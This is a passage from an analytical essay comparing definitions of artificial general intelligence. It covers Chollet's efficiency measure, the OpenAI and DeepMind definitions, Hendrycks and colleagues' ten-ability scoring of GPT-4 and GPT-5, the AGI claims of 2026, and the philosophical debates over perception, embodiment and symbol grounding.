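All the quantities in the denominator are amounts of information. Suppose two people learn a card game, reach a skill of 0.8 and face the same difficulty of 1. Both begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but Anna needs 10 units of practice and Ben needs 90. Anna scores 0.8 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.8 ÷ (10 + 90) = 0.008, so Anna's measured intelligence on this task is five times Ben's. Their speed of play doesn't affect the scores, even if Ben plays each card instantly and Anna spends an hour on each of hers.

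ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, shortens this and defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. In Chollet's measure, "efficiently" means with little prior knowledge and experience, not quickly. The foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks use unfamiliar puzzles with a few examples each. Even in ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive games, efficiency means needing few actions.

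The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent-seeming conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if it could succeed in enough environments, however absurd its design. A time limit wouldn't necessarily exclude it, since lookups can be very fast. On Chollet's measure, the machine would score close to zero because the whole table counts as prior knowledge.

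The form of the input affects how useful those priors are. Chollet recommends comparing AI with people and giving both similar starting knowledge, such as that objects persist. An ARC-AGI puzzle appears as a grid of coloured squares, in which people see shapes immediately. A model that receives the same grid as rows of numbers may have to work out which squares belong together. Both versions contain the same puzzle, but the picture makes better use of what people already know.

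*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) interprets Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data, computing resources and time. This is fair for computing and time, because the definition doesn't penalize their use, but it is misleading about data, because a system that uses more data gets a lower score.

Some critics think the definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. This second objection applies more to the tests than to the definition, and testing other tasks could address it.

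Any measure of learning alone leaves out the ability a system already has. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures the useful structure a system acquires per unit of energy it dissipates in the process. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on this measure, though it may still be very capable, so the paper measures existing ability separately. Chollet similarly distinguishes intelligence from skill, and anyone comparing finished AI systems will usually want to know both.

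Time is easy to add to this kind of formula. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea with

V̄ × ΔK ÷ (C_data + C_energy + C_dev + C_time),

where ΔK is the gain in competence and V̄ measures how well the system stays viable, meaning that it keeps up the conditions for its own existence. The costs are those of data, energy, development and time. To add these costs together, someone has to decide how many seconds are worth one example, and the right exchange rate for a surgeon is unlikely to suit a mathematician.

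The table shows what each definition charges for.

| Definition | Thinking time | Other charges | Form of sensory input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Free | Slow learning, through lost reward | Any symbols |
| Anytime test (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe) | Uses up a limited slot; free in the version without time | Slow learning | Any symbols |
| Bounded optimality (Russell and Subramanian) | Costs whatever the agent loses by waiting | None beyond the limits of the machine | Any, but interpreting it takes time |
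| Space-time embedded intelligence (Orseau and Ring) | Costs whatever changes in the meantime | A limit on the length of the starting program | No separate input |
| Efficient pragmatic general intelligence (Goertzel) | Charged only as computation | All computing resources | No particular sense |
| Adaptation under scarcity (Wang) | Always limited | None as a score; knowledge and resources must be insufficient | No particular sense |
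| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Free | Prior knowledge and experience | Any, but it affects which priors help |

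## Definitions that compare machines with people

The mathematical definitions require someone to choose weights for an endless range of environments. Comparing machines with people makes this choice easier, because human life already provides a list of tasks that matter. But people also have eyes, ears and hands, and they work at a certain pace, so anyone who defines AGI by this comparison has to decide how much of that a machine must match.

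### Work that people are paid to do

OpenAI defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has no separate requirement for perception, speed or bodily skill, so these matter only as far as such work depends on them. A nurse needs good eyes, quick reactions and steady hands, while a tax adviser needs few of these abilities beyond being able to read.

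How much a machine could be unable to do and still qualify therefore depends on how we measure work. If 40% of all wages went to jobs that need a body, a system without one would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work, measured by wages, to qualify. The threshold also changes with the economy. A machine that excelled at every desk job would have fallen far short in 1800, when most people worked on the land, but the same machine might qualify today with no increase in intelligence.

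Speed affects the value of work too. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. In air traffic control, an answer that arrives six hours late is worthless. Under OpenAI's definition, the penalty for latency therefore depends on the job, much as it does under bounded optimality.

Morris and colleagues object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also thought OpenAI probably didn't mean to include robots, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. That evidence is weaker now that OpenAI is hiring roboticists again.

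### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale, Levels of AGI, that rates a system on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. Level 1, "emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5 requires it to outperform everyone. A general system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

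A slow reasoner can meet a standard that covers only "most" tasks. If 30 out of 100 tasks required real-time responses, a system could fail all of them and still reach Level 4 by excelling at the other 70. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise the scale for treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of generality. An agent at their highest level can do every cognitive task that people can, so a system that failed the 30 real-time tasks would not reach it.

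Morris and colleagues don't require a body in their definition of general intelligence, but they accept that a machine might need one to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks. Bodily experience would then be necessary for learning those tasks but still not part of the definition.

The scale also shows how people can agree about a system but disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place that claim at Level 1 and match OpenAI's definition to Level 4.

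Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework, which shares several authors with the Levels of AGI, gives perception a much larger role. It lists perception as one of ten faculties and compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In their view, a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A model with poor visual perception could therefore reach a high Level of AGI but fall short in the newer framework.

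Their requirement is looser than it appears, because they doubt that a system needs every sense to behave intelligently, and they leave touch and smell out of the detailed list. They include controlling a body under "generation", the faculty for producing outputs, along with writing text and operating a computer. They don't specify how to combine the scores within a faculty, so it isn't clear how much lower a system without a body would score. They measure speed separately.

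Burnell and colleagues aim to judge only what a system accomplishes, but they depart from this policy once, when they write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. This exclusion depends on process, because a chess master who sees a good move immediately and a beginner who works it out accomplish the same thing and differ only in how they do it.

Roboticists have proposed a definition that includes the body. *Physical AI* (2026) describes "physical AGI" as a system that can transfer its skills to new objects, places and bodies, and that acts to learn things it will need later. It treats all generality as relative to a stated range of tasks, standard of performance and limit on resources. On this view, a system could be general at mathematics without being general in a kitchen, and neither kind of generality would be the only real one.

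### The well-educated adult

The most detailed definition of this kind comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They set the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from the CHC model of human intelligence, made each worth 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models on them.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
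|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is made up of smaller ones. For visual processing, a system can earn 4 points for understanding images and videos, 3 for producing them, 2 for visual puzzles and 1 for searching a complicated scene. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Some of the resulting weights are odd. Deduction is worth 2 points, the same as keeping a beat and judging simple musical patterns combined, and speed is worth five times as much as deduction.

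The speed score comes from ten tests worth 1 point each. Some measure throughput, such as how fast a system reads or copies text. Others measure latency, such as how soon it reports which way an arrow is pointing. A system earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and reading a thousand times faster than a person earns no extra credit. Unnecessary thinking counts against it, so a reasoning model that spends ten seconds deciding whether 5.11 is larger than 5.9 would lose the point even if it got the answer right.

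GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned the same three points, for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and failed the tests of reaction time, visual search and pointer control. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) adds that GPT-5 sometimes switched to long reasoning for fairly simple tasks. A person who did this would seem overcautious rather than unintelligent.

Speed also affects scores outside its own category. Six of the points for memory retrieval depend on how quickly and easily a system produces ideas and words. Another point, under auditory processing, depends on holding a conversation without long delays.

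### Reaction times without a body

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. But they score reaction time and pointer control, and they compare the pointer test to what psychologists call movement time.

The two choices can be reconciled, because the reaction tests measure only the time between receiving an input and producing an action, which one could reasonably consider a property of the mind. The mouse is virtual, so no finger or motor can slow it down, and some of the tests use only text.

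That time still depends on hardware, though, so moving a model to faster chips could raise its AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the chips are part of the machine's mind, just as neurons are part of ours, and that only cameras and motors are peripheral. This is consistent, but it makes the score a property of a model running on particular equipment, and the same model might score higher when fewer people are using the servers.

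Some people who clearly have general intelligence couldn't score 100%. Near the end of his life, the physicist Stephen Hawking could write only about one word a minute, so he would have lost the point for writing speed, and he couldn't have drawn circles with a mouse. A blind judge would lose all 10 points for vision and 4 more for visual working memory. A full score might be good evidence that a machine has general intelligence, but it can't be a requirement unless we hold machines to a standard that we don't apply to people.

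### What the scores show

In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scores are for older systems, but they show how unevenly AI abilities can develop. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points between the two models, while speed stayed at 3.

The comparison shows that a developer can greatly improve a model's reasoning without improving its results on a set of simple speed tests. But comparing two models isn't enough to establish that reasoning and speed vary independently, and pass-or-fail tests can miss gradual changes.

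Without vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 has 44 of the remaining 70 points, or 63%. It has 13 of the 30 points for those three abilities, or 43%. If w is the share of the total that we give to them, its score is roughly

score = 63% × (1 − w) + 43% × w.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the three abilities a combined weight of w = 0.3, which results in a score of 57% for GPT-5. Leaving these abilities out raises the score to 63%, and giving them half the total weight lowers it to 53%. The choice of weight hardly affects the verdict on GPT-5, because its largest weakness was long-term memory storage. It scored 0 on this ability because it could not store what it learned from one conversation to the next.

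The choice would matter more for a model that had closed its other gaps. A model that earned all 70 of the other points but saw, heard and reacted only as well as GPT-5 would score 83%. If only those 70 points counted towards general intelligence, it would score 100%.

Even without the three categories, the score still depends partly on perception, because eight of the ten points for working memory involve sounds, images or a combination of formats. Removing those eight points as well leaves GPT-5 with 42 out of 62, or 68%. Perception may also affect its reasoning score. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that perception explains many of its remaining errors on visual puzzles, since leading models did better when the same puzzles were described in words.

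Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave an even chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the problems with vision and speed, but thought long-term memory needed a breakthrough.

### Penalising uneven profiles

An average can hide a serious weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues' total allows strength in one ability to make up for complete failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

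M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n]^(1/p),

where the s values are the scores, from 0 to 1, and a lower p gives more influence to the weakest. Take two abilities with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary average, with p = 1, is 0.5. The geometric mean, which the formula approaches as p goes to 0, is 0.3, and the harmonic mean, with p = −1, is 0.18.

Fourati then averages M_p over every value of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

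GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the geometric mean zero regardless of its other scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If we use one hundredth instead, the same calculation on the published scores gives about 36%. A ten-point scale gives no basis for choosing between these replacements, so the 24% figure is much less precise than it looks.

The measure also treats every ability as indispensable. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and a zero for speed would have an ordinary average of 90%, but only about 38% on Fourati's measure. A person with a zero for vision and perfect scores in everything else would get the same results. Fourati argues that a complex system is only as good as its weakest component, but whether speed limits the other abilities depends on the task. Slowness is disastrous when driving but almost harmless when writing a proof.

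As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence, since a percentage on one scale needn't mean the same as a percentage on the other.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a fuzzy concept but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to reporting quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that Huang had said so before, had recently called the term effectively meaningless, and used the announcement to promote the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI trained the model.

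Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another of Hendrycks's co-authors, complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten demanding tasks and suggested that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. BusinessToday's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* reports that Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the tasks.

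AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with many tests that researchers have proposed. Astra's results on professional and scientific benchmarks were strong but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some classic proposals, such as Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other proposals need a robot, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

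On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. These games don't advance until the player acts, so the results are compatible with Astra's 9% in Aggarwal and Welleck's live games. ARC Prize warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

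The AGI Society also cautions against adding together the achievements of different systems. Around the time of the announcement, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. An internal model more powerful than Astra found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A company may have one system that excels at mathematics and another that controls robots without having one that does both.

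The table applies the main definitions to Astra. The last column is a judgement based on these results, because nobody has scored Astra on all the tests the definitions require.

| Definition | Perception | Speed | Bodily skill | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | As far as the work needs it | As far as the work needs it | As far as the work needs it | Not shown |
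| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Adds generality but not required | Level 1 at least, and plausibly higher |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | One of the ten | Measured separately | One kind of output among several | Unknown without tests of all ten |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 20 points directly | 10 points directly | Excluded, apart from a virtual pointer | Probably below 100% because of speed |
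| Physical AGI (*Physical AI*) | Needed for physical tasks | Set by the physical task | Required | No |

Memory is another example. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that whether a model remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes for itself is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar workarounds, such as feeding a model a very long record of earlier work, "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a real long-term memory. Someone who cares only about results should side with Brockman if the notes work equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they would over weeks or months, but a long enough test could settle whether they do.

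### Does "AGI" refer to anything?

One response to this confusion is to drop the term. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many competing definitions and argues that a shared label creates an illusion of agreement. Two laboratories may both say they are building AGI when one wants an automated workforce and the other wants a machine that learns like a child. Researchers would do better to name their specific goal.

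The definition of AGI has also had commercial consequences. Some terms of an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the arrival of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the companies had considered defining it as a system that could earn $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. By September 2026 the agreement no longer included those terms, and Brockman described AGI to reporters as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

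A term can lack an agreed meaning because it is vague or because it is ambiguous. "Bald" is vague because everyone agrees that it concerns hair, but no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. "Football" is ambiguous because an American and an Englishman may use it for different games. Brockman treats "AGI" as vague. On this view, capability has been rising steadily, and people will disagree about whether the previous, current or next model was the first to qualify as AGI.

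The term "AGI" is ambiguous, and better models won't fix that. A model that kept improving at mathematics but never learned to react in time would get closer to AGI by some definitions, but would still lack an essential ability by others.

Each definition of AGI describes a reasonably clear kind of system, even if no such system exists yet, so the term is still meaningful. But "Is it AGI?" is a poor question until the speaker names a definition, because two people who answer it differently may still agree about the machine.

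### Is human intelligence general?

All these definitions assume that people are a good example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, disagreed in a December 2025 podcast, arguing that people are highly specialised. We are good at moving around and dealing with each other, but computers easily beat us at chess, and many animals have abilities we lack. LeCun argued that we seem general to ourselves because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve.

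Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Every finite system has to specialise to some extent, but Hassabis considers the brain general because an architecture like the brain's could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. People evolved to hunt and gather, but they have since invented chess and built airliners.

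LeCun answered with a calculation. A yes-or-no judgement about n on-or-off signals is a rule that assigns an answer to each of their 2^n patterns, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. Two signals have 4 patterns and therefore 16 rules. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which makes the number of possible visual judgements

2^(2^1,000,000).

LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10^15 bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain. The brain can therefore implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these rules, a tiny fraction of the total.

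The calculation is correct, but by this standard even a computer made from the whole visible universe would be "specialised". Physicists estimate that the visible universe can hold something like 10^120 bits, while 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030. Nearly all the rules such a computer would miss are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives these problems almost no weight.

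LeCun's other argument, about efficiency, is better. He accepts that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but says this would be far too slow for most problems. This is Russell and Subramanian's distinction between what is computable and what is feasible.

Hassabis's standard has the opposite weakness. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer can also run any program, including one that learns. An ability that appears only after a million years can't be what we admire in people, who learn a great deal within one lifetime.

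Much of the dispute is about whether general intelligence depends on speed. Hassabis defines generality without reference to speed, whereas LeCun counts an ability only if a system can use it with realistic resources. Both describe people accurately, and LeCun conceded that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

In February 2026 LeCun, Judah Goldfeder and two colleagues proposed a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any important task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would judge progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills instead of checking it against a fixed list of human abilities. This avoids penalising a machine for lacking a human trait it doesn't need.

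As with Chollet's measure, a system could learn quickly and still respond slowly. Whether that is good enough depends on which tasks count as important. If driving is one of them, the system must eventually learn to act in well under a second, but it may never need to if only science and engineering count.

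## Does abstract reasoning have to grow out of perception and action?

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about how general human intelligence is, but not about where it came from. Babies perceive and act before they learn to reason abstractly, and our ancestors could see for hundreds of millions of years before anyone proved a theorem. Some philosophers and roboticists think this order is necessary, and that a machine without senses or a body could never learn to reason as generally as people do. Defining intelligence without mentioning the senses doesn't refute them, because intelligence could still depend on the senses to develop.

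### The argument from evolution

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* describes the shock of discovering it in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a clearer example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at locating the cats until the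 2010s.

Moravec explained this by evolution, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a lesson from the same history about how to do AI. Put together, their argument is:

1. Evolution spent far longer on perception and movement than on abstract reasoning.
2. Whatever took evolution longer is harder to build.
3. Reasoning works only because older sensorimotor abilities support it.
4. So AI researchers should build perception and action first, and general reasoning will then follow fairly easily.

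Brooks's dates are roughly right. He put the first fish at about 550 million years ago and humans in something like their present form at 2.5 million, so human reasoning occupies less than half of one per cent of the time since the first fish. But crows and chimpanzees also solve simple cause-and-effect problems, so some of the foundations of reasoning may be much older than humans.

It is less clear that the time an ability took to evolve measures how hard it is to build. No animal has evolved wheels, yet wheels are easier to build than legs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those two groups,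 the remaining tasks will fit the paradox whatever evolution did. He adds that computer vision improved dramatically around 2012, and that most of the ideas behind it existed before Moravec's book but needed faster chips. Moravec might not have been surprised, since *The Universal Robot* estimates that emulating a brain would take ten thousand of that era's Cray supercomputers.

The claim that reasoning needs sensorimotor support is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's paradox. If abstract thought can't work without that support, programs that lack it should reason badly, but the paradox starts from the observation that they reasoned well. Moravec could answer that those programs were good only at narrow problems. Narayanan largely agrees, because symbolic programs broke down outside closed domains with fixed rules, and suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that can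 be learned on its own. Narayanan wrote this before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which fit Moravec's view that reasoning is the easier part to build but count against the conclusion that builders must leave it until last.

Brooks tried to follow the evolutionary path in practice. According to University at Buffalo's *Brooks* (2003), he proposed starting with simple but complete creatures, such as robotic insects, that sense the world continually instead of storing a model of it. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) describes how such a robot might work. One module makes it wander, another steers it around obstacles, and a third stops it when something looms ahead. Fixed priorities between the modules determine which one controls the robot, so it appears to choose between goals without reasoning about them.

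Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount of behaviour can work this way, but doubts that adding more modules would eventually produce thought. A creature with the concept "red" can recognise that an apple and a pot of paint share a property, and wonder whether something else might share it too. A robot can stop short of a wall without doing either. Brooks later co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a real success for his method, but work on insect-like robots has not led to robots capable of abstract reasoning such as mathematics.

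### What symbols stand for

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a different argument, which concerns meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar sign leads to a definition made of more unfamiliar signs, and we never find out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought that a computer program that only manipulates symbols is in this position. The argument has four steps:

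1. The shape of a symbol, and the rules for combining it with others, don't give it a meaning.
2. Definitions can pass meaning from one symbol to another, but some symbols must first get it in another way.
3. They can get it only from an ability to pick out the things they name from sensory input.
4. So a system without senses has no symbols that mean anything to it, and therefore can't understand.

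Harnad also explained how a few sensory categories could support a whole language. If a child has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight, telling them that a zebra is a horse with stripes lets them recognise the first zebra they see. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated that a person would need to know about 1% of the words in a dictionary already to learn the rest from its definitions. Even if Harnad is right, then, people can learn most of a vocabulary from verbal descriptions.

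The first two steps are plausible for words like "zebra" but less so for mathematics. A mathematician learns what a group is from a short list of axioms, and there is nothing to look at. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues more generally that symbols may well get their meaning from other symbols. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, concedes that words such as "if" need no grounding because they have a use but no referent. These words make up a small part of the dictionary, but much of deduction depends on them.

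Philosophers have challenged the appeal to the senses. John Searle, whose Chinese room argument inspired Harnad's, imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions without understanding a word. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that, for Searle, adding cameras and microphones would not produce understanding, because the person inside would only receive more symbols. Harnad replies that Searle could carry out a chatbot's program by hand but could not become a robot that way, because sensing is more than computation.

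*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), however, points out that Harnad was originally criticizing symbolic AI. He even recommended neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, for connecting words to things. But he wanted those networks to learn from sensory input, and in 2024 he still denied that ChatGPT understands anything.

If general intelligence is defined as a capability, the most damaging objection to Harnad's grounding argument comes from Harnad himself. In a note to the 1990 paper, he says that grounding is a problem for theories of the mind and not for AI in general. If symbols alone produced all the performance engineers wanted, they would have no reason to demand that the symbols have intrinsic meaning. His argument therefore can't be used to decide whether a machine without senses could be a general problem solver.

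Harnad expected ungrounded programs to make absurd mistakes, such as not knowing that a telephone still exists after you hang up and leave the room. He also thought that access to all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Language models learned to handle questions like the telephone one from text, and Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He was therefore too pessimistic about performance. These results don't count against his claim about understanding, but only because no performance on text could, however good.

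### Skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He was interested in what he called skilled coping, such as the way an experienced driver changes gear or people in a lift stand a comfortable distance apart. A learner driver follows rules about speeds and gears, but an expert simply responds to the road. Dreyfus reasoned roughly as follows:

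1. Experts respond directly to situations, without applying rules or comparing options.
2. They can do this because they have bodies, which give them needs and make some features of a situation stand out.
3. Deliberate reasoning depends on the same ability, because no list of rules can determine which facts are relevant.
4. So a machine without a body will not reason well about open-ended problems.

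To test the idea that experts don't deliberate, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. But the test involved only one player and was hardly a controlled experiment, and in Moxley's study experts' moves improved when they had time to think.

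Fast, effortless responses may also involve concepts. Kirsh points out that a speaker chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds. The choice must draw on concepts of some sort, though the speaker is unaware of making it. The philosopher John McDowell similarly argued against Dreyfus, in a debate in the 2000s, that skilled action draws on a person's concepts even when the person isn't reflecting on it.

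Dreyfus's best argument is about relevance. If a program needs a rule to decide which facts matter, it needs another rule to decide when that rule applies, and so on without end. People avoid this because at some point they just see what matters. But training can give a machine a similar ability without a body. For example, the chess network that reached grandmaster level without search picks good moves without consulting explicit rules of strategy. Dreyfus was right that expertise doesn't consist of following rules, and much of the AI of his day failed for the reason he gave. The success of trained networks supports that criticism, but it also removes much of the reason to think that only a body could supply what the rules could not.

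### LeCun and the house cat

LeCun has often said that leading AI systems understand the physical world less well than a house cat, which can plan a jump onto a crowded shelf and has some idea of what will happen if it pushes a glass off. In 2024 he often pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without any training, but no robot could do either. He concluded that machines need a "world model", which predicts how a situation will develop and what an action would change, and that they will learn one mainly from video and other sensory data. He has since left Meta to start a company that pursues this approach.

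LeCun supported this with an estimate of how much data a child takes in. A large language model of the time had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerves at 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 s × 20 million bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

On these figures the child has received more than fifty times as much data as the model. By 2025 LeCun was using 2 megabytes a second and a larger body of text, which made the two totals about equal. Neither comparison measures how much the child can learn from the data, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. A child born blind receives none of this visual data and can still learn to reason.

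The comparison with driving is harder to dismiss. Self-driving cars now carry passengers, and Narayanan considers them much safer than human drivers, so machines can acquire this skill. But they have needed far more than 20 hours of practice. If general intelligence means learning new skills from little experience, as Chollet proposes, their need for so much practice is evidence that machines still lack some of it. If it means performing well on most cognitive tasks, a system could have it and still be worse than a cat at jumping.

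### Perception as a scaffold

*Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (Sminchisescu, 2026) defends a more moderate kind of dependence. People first acquire concepts by perceiving, acting and talking to each other, and mathematicians still use diagrams and spatial intuition to think about structures that nobody could see. Perception therefore supports abstract thought, but it doesn't determine what people can go on to think. Once a formal system exists, they can develop it by proving theorems, which ordinarily doesn't involve observation.

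Scaffolding from early experience is important for perception itself. Sminchisescu cites a 1970 study by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, who raised kittens in surroundings with stripes in only one direction. The kittens later behaved as if they couldn't see edges in the other direction. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein had shown that movement matters too. They linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around and carried the other in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to judge depth normally. The damage in both experiments was to the kittens' vision, though, and neither tested whether abstract reasoning needs the same support.

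Sminchisescu infers the role of perception in reasoning mainly from human development. This inference is weak because all human mathematicians have perceived the world, so we can't learn from their histories what would happen to a reasoner that hadn't. His point about science is stronger. A physicist needs observations to find out which of many consistent theories is true of our world, so a reasoner without any perception, direct or second-hand, could do mathematics but not much physics.

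### Turing's teleprinter and Newell and Simon's symbols

The argument that abstract reasoning can be independent of perception and action dates from the beginnings of AI. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked this arrangement because it separated physical from intellectual abilities fairly sharply, and he didn't want to penalise a machine for its appearance.

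Typed messages hide a machine's body, but they still reveal how fast it answers. In Turing's sample conversation, the player being questioned takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100. A machine trying to pass for a person must avoid answering too quickly, and presumably too slowly as well. Turing was also less committed to disembodied AI than his game suggests. At the end of the paper, he proposed starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English, and he recommended trying both.

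Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a bolder claim in 1976. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) describes it as the conjecture that a physical symbol system is all that general intelligent action requires. Such a system stores symbols as physical patterns and follows rules for combining and changing them. A computer or a person with pencil and paper would qualify. The hypothesis doesn't require any particular sense or body. Newell and Simon described general intelligent action as behaviour that suits the system's goals and the demands of its environment "within some limits of speed and complexity". They didn't specify those limits, so the hypothesis doesn't determine how slow a general intelligence can be.

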